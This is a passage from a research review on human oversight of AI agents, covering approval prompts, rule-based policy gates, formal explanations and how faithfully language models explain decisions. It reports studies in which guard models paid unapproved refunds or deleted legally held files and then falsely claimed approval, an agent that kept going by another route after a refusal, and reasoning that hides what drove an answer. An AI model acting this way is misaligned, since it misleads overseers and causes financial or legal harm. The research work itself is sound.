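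*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Some participants reviewed every action individually. Others reviewed only the ten actions that a language model had flagged, and the rest first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action. The table shows how often people approved an unnecessary action when the software asked them.

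| Unnecessary action | Approved each action | Saw flagged actions | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

These participants refused far more often than the testers in Anthropic's study. Their session was short, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved. But some of the unnecessary actions were fairly harmless, and a participant may have approved the call to the airport because it seemed helpful.

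The model's flags didn't make people more cautious. Seven of the ten flagged actions were unnecessary, but participants approved those seven slightly more often than people who saw all 18 actions did. The prompts didn't include the model's reasons for flagging actions. An explanation such as "You did not ask for this purchase" might have changed the result, but Yan didn't test one.

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Their approval rate partly reflects who was left to answer, since anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompt and could not refuse. But even counting the automatic blocks, this group stopped only 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve each action. Some people in the rule-setting group also joined after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

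People who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds per action. That is enough time to read a core with two or three constraints, but hardly enough to check whether the account record is out of date.

### Fewer prompts and better prompts

Many users avoid the problem by turning prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and attributed 105 of them partly to the way users reviewed actions. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions without any prompt, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Explanations might help in the 31 cases with uninformative prompts, but not in the 80 where users had allowed actions without one.

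It may be better for agents to ask for approval less often than to ask about everything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that approval prompts fell by 84% when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access. The remaining prompts can include an explanation of why an action is risky. According to the paper, some products currently ask for approval without giving any context.

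Users who approve most actions may also supervise the agent in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the intended limit, and an explanation of each block wouldn't have answered that question.

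Policy gates could reduce approval fatigue by handling clear cases automatically. The refund case doesn't need a manager unless somebody wants an exception or doubts a fact. The explanation would then reach a person who has a reason to read it, as in the planning studies.

### When explanations make people accept wrong answers

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice from an AI system. An explanation could reduce overreliance by revealing a mistake, or increase it by making the advice more convincing.

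*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice given with and without a plain-language explanation. Explanations improved decisions overall, but only because people followed correct advice more often (74.6% with explanations, 69.9% without). People did not reject wrong advice more often (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance).

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that the effect of an explanation's format depended on the reader's experience with AI. People with no experience switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time when it came with a text explanation, compared with 40.2% across all types of explanation. People with experience switched 36.9% of the time with text and 59.0% with bar charts. An explanation format that works for the engineers who build a gate may therefore work badly for the managers who use it.

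Giving people the underlying evidence may be safer than giving them an explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested ways to help people check an AI system's answers against a document. When the answer was a list or a summary, people relied on it more if they had a language model's explanation, and they were somewhat less accurate than with the document itself. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the explanations tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence tended to report relying on it less. These correlations were small, and people may have looked at the evidence because they already distrusted the AI.

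Some explanations aim to make people more critical. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which people reasoned more critically when they saw inconsistencies between a model's output and its explanation. A core also draws attention to an inconsistency, but between the action and the rules, and it gives a manager no reason to doubt the rules or the facts.

In all these experiments, the explanations supported an answer that could itself be wrong. A core is valid even if it rests on an outdated record, but a manager may take it as proof that the refund should not go through. The experiments suggest that a core might make the manager less likely to question a block based on an outdated record, though none of them tested this.

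A date next to each fact could help. The date in "The account is not on file (last updated 14 months ago)" gives the manager a reason to check.

### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
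- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop the system.

The article doesn't require any particular kind of explanation. A core could help someone interpret a gate's decision, and a list of corrections could help them decide whether to reverse it. But a button for refusing an action only lets them intervene, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that many people would rarely use it, even when they should.

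These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness could.

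### From choosing goals to judging a blocked refund

The planning results carry over best to people who maintain rules. When R4 requires a same-day refund that R1 and R2 forbid, a maintainer has to decide which rules should give way. Like the parent with the dinner and the match, the maintainer must choose what to give up, usually has time to think, and can try several options before changing anything.

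A manager with a blocked refund has a different task, for several reasons.

- **No score.** Participants in the planning studies knew how many points each goal was worth. A manager has to weigh the customer's interests against the risk of fraud, and the right decision may be to leave the block in place.
- **No free attempts.** Participants could test one selection after another and keep the best. A refund to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.
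- **Possible errors in the facts and rules.** The descriptions of the planning tasks were correct by design, so participants never had to notice a false conflict.
- **Smaller conflicts.** Eifler and colleagues deliberately used mostly conflicts of more than two goals, because people can easily find and remember pairs. {F3, R2} is a pair, so an explanation might add little for a manager who already knows the policy.

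The first two differences might make explanations less useful than they were in the planning studies. They might also make them more useful, because a manager can't find the answer by trial and error. The third difference is more serious because it concerns the cases that most need a human overseer.

Research on system administrators deals with a situation closer to blocked actions. When a legitimate user can't open a file, an administrator has to change the access rules without letting in anyone else. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that many security mistakes came from trial and error, with administrators granting more and more access until the request worked. The paper attributes this partly to uninformative error messages.

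Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, then tested better messages by giving 32 administrators six real access problems to solve. With the improved logs, insecure fixes fell from 27 to one, and diagnosis took 64.2% less time on average. This is encouraging for policy gates, because the administrators had to correct a block without removing the protection behind it. But the logs were not minimal cores or corrections, and the study involved no AI agent. The administrators also worked only on cases in which the user should have had access, whereas a manager has to recognise requests that should stay blocked as well.

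*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains an agent's action by working out which policies the agent would have broken had it not taken that action. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) evaluates how language models explain denied requests. But no published study seems to have compared people's decisions about AI agents' blocked tool calls with and without an explanation of the conflict.

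Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Managers could review a long series of blocked refunds, in which most blocks are right but some result from a wrong limit or an outdated record. One group would see only "blocked", another a single core, and a third every core and the possible corrections. The researchers would count how many wrong blocks each group reversed and how many correct ones it left alone. The analysis would include all managers, even those who never opened an explanation.

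## Can a language model put a formal explanation into plain words without changing it?

A manager can do little with a core such as {F3, R2} until someone puts it into words. A language model can do this and also let the manager ask questions in ordinary language. But the solver's proof doesn't guarantee that the model's wording is accurate. In tests so far, models have often left out part of the explanation, and an omission is harder to notice than a false statement.

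### From a question to an answer

In the planning assistant that Fouilhé and colleagues built, a parent might ask, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" A language model classifies this as a question about how to meet a goal and identifies the goal as dinner. An ordinary program then works out from the corrections that meeting this goal requires cancelling the sports match. The language model turns this result into a sentence.

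*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for the mathematical models that companies use to plan production or deliveries. If no plan is possible, a user can ask how much extra capacity would allow one. A solver calculates the smallest increase, and the language model reports it.

Suppose a manager asks about the blocked refund, "Would my approval be enough?"

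| Step | In the refund case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A language model turns the question into a query | Let *approved* vary, keep everything else fixed, and test whether the refund can go through | The query also lets the account vary |
| The solver answers the query | It can't, because F3 and R2 still conflict with *refund* | Nothing, as long as the query, rules and facts are right |
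| The language model chooses what to report | F3 and R2 | It leaves something out |
| The language model writes the answer | "No, the account also has to be on file." | It changes a condition or adds advice that no solver has checked |

Only the solver's step comes with a guarantee. If the query lets the account vary too, the solver will correctly find that such a refund is possible, but the manager will be wrongly told that an approval is enough.

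The language model answers some questions without calling a solver. In *IPEXCO*, Eifler and Fouilhé show a conversation in which the user gets a list of three conflicts and asks whether one goal is in all of them. The model names the goal of taking groceries to the grandmother, then confirms that dropping it would be enough to resolve the conflicts. This is correct if the list is complete. With a partial list, the same reasoning could give a wrong answer, and the user could not tell that the model had answered without the solver.

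### Understanding the question

Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions from their user study. The language model had correctly identified both the type of question and the goals in 91 of them. Most of the errors were fairly harmless. The model asked for a clarification it didn't need, or answered from earlier results when it should have requested new ones, and the user usually had to ask again.

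The test was easier than handling a manager's questions would be. Participants picked 61.7% of all the questions from suggestions that a language model wrote for them. If the sample had the same mix, only about 38 of its questions were in people's own words, and the error rate for those could have been as high as 24%. The researchers also switched off the part of the system that turns new goals into logic, so the model only had to match questions to goals on a fixed list. However, they used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now well behind the best ones.

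As a safeguard, their system tells users how it understood the question before it answers. For the refund, it could display "Could this refund go through if a manager approved it and nothing else changed?" A manager can check that sentence without knowing formal logic.

The researchers did not measure whether the answers matched the computed conflicts and corrections, because they considered the correctness of a summary hard to measure.

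### A true reason that doesn't help

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V measured whether acting on an explanation would get a denied request allowed. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the US, but its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. The explanation from the model Gemma-4-12B mentions only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be denied again because of the home.

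To build the test, Arunkumar turned seven existing sets of rules into programs. Two are example policies in Cedar, and two are templates for Gatekeeper, which controls what may run on a computer cluster. The other three are US eligibility rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each program bases its decision on only five to ten facts, so another program could check every possible case and compute all the reasons (AXps) for each denial. Arunkumar then drew 60 denials from each set of rules, 30 with several reasons and 30 with a single reason, for a total of 420.

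An explanation passes if changing facts it cites could get the request allowed without changing what the person is asking for. The cited facts must therefore include a whole CXp.

In the refund case, the explanation "The refund is over $200 and has no approval" is true and contains the complete AXp {F1, F2}. But it fails, because changing the amount or the approval would not put the account on file. An explanation that cites only the account also fails, while one that cites both the approval and the account passes. If the customer is asking for $450, lowering the amount to $200 wouldn't count as a solution, because the amount is part of the request.

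The failure follows from the hitting-set duality. A single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason, and {F1, F2} and {F3} share none. In six of the seven rule sets, at least 95% of the denials with several reasons had no single reason that was enough. The exception was Cedar's GitHub example, in which the reasons share a fact about the user's role.

A language model listed the facts that each explanation cited as reasons, and a program tested whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. Arunkumar also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels matched the automated verdicts in 95% of cases.

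### Results by model and prompt

Most of the prompts gave the model the rules, the request and the decision, but no solver result. The default prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another version also asked for every rule or missing permission that caused the denial. Other versions asked for an explanation addressed to the person who made the request, or left out the rules.

Arunkumar tested 20 models, and the table shows the results for 12 of them on denials with several reasons. The 11 smallest models passed between 23% and 70% of the time with the default prompt, and the table includes the worst and best of them.

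| Model | Gives a true reason in full | Passes with the default prompt | Passes when asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 77% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 54% | 84% |
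| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 44% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% | 70% | 84% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92% | 40% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88% | 23% | 84% |

With the default prompt, Gemma-3-12B gave a true reason in full 88% of the time but passed only 23% of the time. Gemma-4-31B gave a true reason in full less often but passed 97% of the time. An explanation can pass by citing one fact from each reason, without giving any reason in full. Across all 20 models, knowing that an explanation gave a true reason did not help predict whether it would pass.

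The number of reasons mattered a great deal. The table shows average pass rates.

| Reasons for the denial | Small models | Small models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning switched on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

A good current model would therefore probably explain the shop's blocked refund correctly even without a solver, since there are only two reasons. It would be less reliable for an applicant who fails five eligibility rules.

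Removing the rules from the prompt reduced Gemma-4-31B's pass rate from 97% to 58%. Addressing the person helped most of the small models, but mainly because it let them write more. Asking three small models to state exactly what would need to change made almost no difference.

Arunkumar also tested models on an invented gate for agents' tool calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 75% of the time when the prompt described the gate as stopping at the first matching rule, and every time when it described the rules as independent and their order as meaningless. Reversing the order of the rules in the original prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate from 32% to 65%, although the order never affected a decision. The reason someone receives can depend on the order of the list, as with a solver's first core.

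### Giving the model the solver's result

Two of Arunkumar's prompts test the last step of the pipeline. One contained the smallest change that would get the request allowed, which a program had computed, and the other contained every reason. The same three small models wrote the explanations.

| Model | Default prompt | Asked what to change | Given the smallest change | Given every reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
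| Qwen3-14B | 40% | 34% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23% | 25% | 79% | over 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 29% | 58% | 87% |

The computed results helped a great deal, but the models didn't always include them in their explanations. With the correct change in its prompt and an instruction to include it, Llama-3.1-8B still failed 42% of the time. Part of this is measurement error, because the scoring ignored facts that an explanation mentioned only as advice and not as a reason. Nobody has published the same test with frontier models, which might fail far less often.

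An explanation can also pass but give advice that doesn't work as written, because it can cite the right facts and propose the wrong values. Arunkumar therefore extracted the changes that explanations proposed and ran the corrected requests through the rules. With the smallest change in the prompt, the advice worked in 30% to 69% of explanations, depending on the model. No one checked the extracted changes by hand, so these figures are less certain.

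*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) also found omissions when a language model started from a minimal conflict. In two applications, the explanations were 64% and 69% complete on average, compared with 84% and 85% with a graph of the reasons in the prompt. Even without the graph, the model could fully explain conflicts with fewer than five reasons, so short conflicts seem fairly safe to put into plain words.

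### Asking another model to check

Organisations often use one language model to judge another's answers. Arunkumar had three such judges rate 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly those facts would get the request allowed, and how good the explanation was overall.

The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for how true their reasons were. The table shows how well each rating separated explanations that passed the test from ones that failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

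| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on them work? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Two of the judges were good at predicting whether the advice would work, but only when they were asked that question. A shop that asked its judge whether the explanation was accurate would approve "The refund has no manager's approval" and never learn about the account. The shop would also need the exact test to find out that Qwen3.8-27B was a poor judge.

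### Translating the explanation back

A stricter check translates the explanation back into logic and compares the result with the original. Amrollahi and colleagues did this for rules, as described earlier. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) applies the check to certificates, the records that verification programs produce to support their results. For example, a certificate might list the steps by which a bank's process can reach a forbidden state.

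They trained two small neural networks. One writes an explanation of the certificate, copying the names of states directly from it. The other sees only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the certificate. If *C* is the set of facts in the original and *C′* the set in the reconstruction, a program calculates

soundness = |*C* ∩ *C′*| / |*C′*|

coverage = |*C* ∩ *C′*| / |*C*|

An explanation passes if its soundness is 100%, which means that the reconstruction contains nothing that wasn't in the original.

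On 420 certificates, the networks passed 61.7% of the time with their best single setting. The rate rose to 90.0% with a method that could try up to 37 settings per certificate and keep the explanation with the highest coverage. The best pair of general-purpose language models, with Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles, passed 76.1% of the time. But the language models had only one attempt at each certificate, and the researchers acknowledge that picking the best of several was possible for these models too. The check is very strict about names. One explanation failed because Claude wrote "CounterPartyExposure" with a capital P, a difference that is unlikely to mislead an auditor.

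The check can reject good explanations. When the researchers gave the second network correct reference texts, it made a mistake in 3.6% of cases. For oversight, the errors that it can miss are more important:

- Omissions. One explanation left out one of eight facts and still passed. For the refund, an explanation that gives only F1, F2 and R1 has a soundness of 100%, although its coverage of the two cores together is 60%.
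- Vague wording that the second network interprets generously. "The refund is over the limit" might come back as a $200 limit because the network expects that number.
- Anything that isn't in the set of facts. "You only need a manager's approval" could come back as F1, F2 and R1, and the misleading "only" would disappear.
- Errors in the original, such as the $2,000 limit, if the explanation repeats them accurately.

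Rodriguez and colleagues accept some omissions because leaving out steps can make a long list clearer. Omissions are reasonable for a path through a process but not for a minimal core, because the remaining members no longer conflict if one is missing. A check on cores should therefore require full coverage as well as full soundness. If there are several cores, it should compare the explanation with all of them.

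The result also depends on which model translates the explanation back into formal terms. Explanations generally passed more often when the same language model did both translations than when two different models did, which suggests that a model can interpret its own phrasing more easily. A manager may not find that phrasing as easy to interpret, so using a different model for the second translation is probably the better test.

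### When fixed templates are better

A template is a sentence that a person writes in advance, with gaps for a program to fill. With one template for each rule, plus an opening and a closing sentence, the shop's gate could produce this message:

"This refund is blocked for two reasons. Refunds over $200 need a manager's approval, and this refund of $450 has none. Refunds go only to the account on file, and account 7731 is not on file. Both problems must be resolved."

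A person can check each template once, and the program then uses it the same way every time. The program should take the $200 from the rule itself, because otherwise the message will be wrong as soon as someone changes the limit. With a few dozen rules, writing the templates might take a day.

Templates work less well for long cores. The template version of Eifler and Fouilhé's platform answers a question by listing every conflict, and listing a timetable's minimal core of 59 constraints this way would take 59 sentences. But a shorter list can leave out reasons the reader needs. According to Arunkumar, US guidance on credit denials advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, but an applicant who was denied for five independent reasons and is told only four can fix those four and still be denied again.

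Language models make long texts easier to read. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), a model reworded automatically generated accounts of a robot's plans. Its versions of the two more detailed kinds were 19% and 76% easier to read, while the shortest kind was already easy and didn't improve significantly. To check whether the meaning had changed, the researchers used only a score for the overall similarity of two texts, which could well stay high if the new version lost the word "not" or turned $200 into $2,000.

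Templates are the better choice for explaining a blocked tool call with a short core. The people who read these messages make decisions about money or access, often within seconds, and the text is short enough to read well even when it comes from a template. Templates are also better for audit logs, where an auditor may want to search for identical wording, and for notices that tell customers what they have to change.

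Language models are more useful where nobody could write the templates in advance. For example, a maintainer may want a summary of a conflict between 40 rules, or a new employee may want to know what "on file" means. In Fouilhé and colleagues' user study, people found generated answers more helpful than templates but did not make better decisions with them. The solver's full list should appear next to the summary so the maintainer can look up anything that seems to be missing.

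The two also work well together. The gate can show the template message first and let the manager ask a language model about it. If the manager asks whether one approval would be enough, the software should send that question to the solver and insert the solver's yes or no directly into the reply, so that the model writes only the rest.

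## How do formal explanations compare with neural explanation techniques?

A solver can explain the gate's decisions exactly because the gate's rules are written down. Nobody wrote rules for the agent that proposed the refund. It is a neural network with billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers explain such a model's behavior in three main ways. Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Stated reasoning is whatever the model writes about its reasons. Internal analysis examines activations, the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output.

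The table shows what each technique might contribute after the gate blocks the $450 refund. The results in the last three rows are invented.

| Technique | What it explains | Possible result | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | The gate's decision | F3 and R2 rule out the refund | Why the agent proposed it |
| Attribution | How the model's output depends on its input | The customer's complaint did most to make the refund call likely | Whether the rules allow the refund |
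| Stated reasoning | The reasons the model gives | "The manager has already approved this." | Whether that is true, and whether it influenced the model |
| Internal analysis | The information in the activations | The model registered that the account was new | Whether the model used that information |

Only the core comes with a proof, but it is also the only one of the four that says nothing about the model.

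### Scores for each fact

LIME and SHAP are the best-known attribution methods. LIME makes many altered copies of an input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original, and uses the weights in that sum as the attribution scores.

SHAP is based on a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that the facts of a case become known one at a time. A fact's score is the average change in the expected output when that fact becomes known, taken over every possible order. For *n* facts, the score of fact *i* is

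φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over all sets *S* of the other facts, and *v*(*S*) is the average output over all cases that match the actual case on the facts in *S*.

These scores can disagree with an AXp, the minimal set of facts that guarantees a decision. Suppose a system decides how many days a customer waits for a payment:

- If the account is on file, the wait is one day.
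- If the account is not on file but the identity is verified, there is no wait, because the shop issues store credit.
- If neither holds, the wait is four days while the shop investigates.

A verified customer with an account on file waits one day. Having the account on file guarantees this wait whether or not the customer is verified, so the only AXp is {account}. The Shapley scores are calculated with all four combinations of the two facts equally likely, which makes the average wait 1.5 days.

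| Which fact becomes known first | Change due to the account | Change due to the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Account | from 1.5 to 1 (−0.5) | from 1 to 1 (0) |
| Identity | from 0.5 to 1 (+0.5) | from 1.5 to 0.5 (−1) |
| Shapley score (average) | 0 | −0.5 |

The fact that determines the result gets a score of zero, while the fact that has no effect on it gets −0.5. Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have published similar cases, including some with only yes-or-no decisions, and argue that such scores can mislead people who rely on them.

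One reply is that the scores are meant to divide up the difference between this customer's wait and the average wait, not to show which facts are sufficient. The account gets zero because knowing it shortens the expected wait when the facts are considered in one order and lengthens it in the other.

Another reply is that the equal probabilities are unrealistic. Suppose 90% of customers have an account on file and 90% are verified, independently of each other. The average wait is then 0.94 days, and the scores become 0.08 for the account and −0.02 for the identity. The account now ranks first, but a reader could still misinterpret the identity's score.

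Shapley's formula also works with a different value function. If *v*(*S*) is 1 when the facts in *S* guarantee the result and 0 otherwise, the account scores 1 and the identity scores 0. Some critics of SHAP have proposed similar repairs. But this version requires checking whether sets of facts are sufficient, so it loses much of SHAP's speed advantage.

This dispute hardly matters for a policy gate, because a solver can find the exact AXp. For a large model, there may be no exact alternative to methods such as SHAP and LIME. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that these methods assume the network behaves almost linearly near the input. A model that refuses every refund until one particular sentence appears in the conversation would violate that assumption.

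Methods that look for sufficient facts without proving them sufficient can return facts that aren't. Marques-Silva cites an explanation of a bank's loan decision that was consistent with both approving and refusing the loan. Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors, which uses sampling to search for a set of features that nearly guarantees the output. They checked its explanations of image classifiers with a verifier, a program that can prove what a network does on a whole range of inputs. Only 25% of the explanations were sufficient for handwritten digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for small photographs. The test is strict, because a single exception counts as a failure and Anchors is meant to give only a high probability, but an attacker would also need only one exception.

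### Reasons that the model writes

Stated reasoning is the easiest explanation to get and to read. Its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what produced the decision, is hard to measure because nobody knows the true reasons. Researchers therefore create situations in which they know at least one of the true reasons.

A common way to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer is to ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint must have influenced it, and researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. When Anthropic researchers ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

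Both models are now old, and the hints were simple enough to use without writing anything about them. A model that needs many written steps to work out a plan has less opportunity to leave out the crucial one, so its reasoning may be more informative than the reasoning in these tests.

An experiment on refunds is closer to the problem of oversight. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models acting as a policy gate. A large model in the cloud sends requests to a small model on the user's device, called the guard. For each item, the guard can carry out the request, skip it or ask the user.

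One set of tasks uses almost the same rule as R1, requiring a manager's approval for refunds over $200. The guard has to work out from each record whether the refund may go through. In a queue of ten refunds, the seventh is over the limit and has no approval. In one version, the third is also over the limit but has an approval, so the guard is right to pay it. In the other, the third is an ordinary refund. Two more sets of tasks have the same design but use files under a legal hold and software packages still in use.

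All 13 models broke the rule more often after the similar item. The table gives the results for five of them, with the three sets of tasks combined.

| Guard | Violations after an ordinary item | Violations after a similar, permitted item |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.1% |

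These figures come from the sampling settings that produced the largest effect for each model. When all the models used the same setting, Qwen3.8-27B committed no violations. All the models are small enough to run on one graphics processor. The leading companies' best models might do much better, but Tian and colleagues did not measure them.

In these tests, the models ran without a chain of thought, so their reasons appear only in closing summaries and in the one-word verdicts that some versions of the prompt requested. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B paid an unapproved refund of $2,400. Its summary listed both that refund and an earlier one of $2,150 as approved by a manager, but only the earlier one was. When the third item in the same queue was an ordinary refund, the same model stopped at the $2,400 refund and asked the user what to do, noting that the refund was over the limit and had no approval.

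Nemotron labelled a refund a violation, paid it anyway, and then wrote in its summary that a manager had approved it. Granite-4.2-8B deleted a file under a legal hold and reported that the legal department had released it, but the department had released a different file.

Tian and colleagues quote these as examples and don't report how often they occur. The one-word verdicts better show what usually happens. In four models, most of the additional violations came with the verdict "ALLOWED", so these guards seem to have been mistaken about the refund rather than aware that they were breaking the rule. But the model also wrote the verdict, which could be wrong for the same reason as the decision.

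A false reason of this kind is worse for an auditor than no reason, because the summary cites a manager's real approval and the auditor would have to compare refund numbers to see that it was for a different refund. A policy gate that looks up the approval for each refund would block the $2,400 payment and report the amount, the missing approval and R1, regardless of the outcome four refunds earlier.

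A gate of that kind also gives the same answer when a request is repeated. Tian and colleagues sent each forbidden request ten times, each time in a new session. Nemotron carried out 75% of the items at least once when a similar permitted item came first, and 18% when none did.

### Changing the history to find the cause

Tian and colleagues edited the history and reran the models to find out why the guards made these mistakes. This method is related to attribution, but it tests a specific suspected cause instead of scoring every part of the input.

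In runs where the guard had rightly carried out the request for the third item, researchers replaced only that action with "skip", leaving the record of the item and its approval unchanged. The guards then skipped the forbidden seventh item more often. When the researchers replaced the action with "ask the user" instead, the guards asked about the seventh item more often. In seven models, the later action followed the earlier one in both tests. Making the "skip" edit to an ordinary third item had only about a fifth as much effect on how often the guards skipped the seventh.

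Deleting the similar item from the history cut the probability of the violation by over 90% in the two smaller Qwen models, after allowing for the effect of deleting an ordinary item. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the deletion cut it by only 23% to 31%, so most of that model's violations had other causes.

The size of the preceding approved refund also affected how often Qwen3.5-4B paid the unapproved $2,400 refund. The table shows how often it did so for each size, with 96 runs per figure.

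| Earlier approved refund | Paid the unapproved $2,400 |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| $210 | 13.5% |
| $800 | 20.8% |
| $2,150 | 56.2% |
| $8,000 | 69.8% |

These results suggest that the guards repeated their earlier decision on a similar item instead of checking the new one. None of the summaries that Tian and colleagues quote gives this as the reason. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model they tested. They note that a system with access to the true status could simply block the action, as a policy gate does.

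They also tried to correct the models themselves by training small additions to 11 of the guards on the decisions of Qwen3.8-27B. The training queues contained both a permitted and a forbidden item of the same kind. Afterwards the guards committed almost no violations on new queues of the three original types, but for two of the models the improvement did not clearly carry over to new types of task.

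Rerunning an agent with an edited history requires access to the model and the complete history. It also takes many runs, because a model can respond differently each time. Reruns test only the causes that somebody thought of. For example, a shop could rerun its agent without a particular document to see whether it still proposes the refund, but someone would have to suspect that document first.

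### Reading activations

Internal analysis could in principle find causes that nobody suspected. Its simplest tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that someone trains to detect a particular property of the input.

Tian and colleagues trained probes on two Qwen models. The probes perfectly distinguished the forbidden seventh item from an ordinary one, even in the version of the queue that led the guards into violations. But they also gave the permitted third item a score typical of forbidden ones, so the scores reflected whether an item carried a restriction, regardless of whether anyone had lifted it. The result for the seventh item therefore does not show that the guards knew it was forbidden and went ahead anyway.

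The researchers also compared the activations from the two versions of the queue and found the direction in which they differed on average. Removing that direction from the activations did not stop the violations. A clear difference in a model's activations may therefore have little effect on its behavior.

Other tools don't require anyone to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as text about deadlines. Some language models are trained to read another model's activations and describe them in words. In the refund example, such a tool might report that the agent was processing a threat from the customer.

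Researchers need known answers to test these descriptions. One approach is to train a secret into a model, such as a word it must never reveal, and see whether the tool can recover it. But a planted secret may be easier to find than a habit that emerged from ordinary training. The describing model may also be guessing. If an insistent customer got a refund, "pressure from the customer" is a plausible description whatever the activations contain. A description is more convincing if changing the relevant activations makes the model behave as the description predicts.

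### A guarantee for a neural network

For an image classifier, an AXp is a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the result while the other pixels vary.

To find a sufficient set of features, a program checks whether any input has the same values for the chosen features but gets a different result. If no such input exists, the chosen features are sufficient. The deletion algorithm makes one such check, called a verification query, for each feature.

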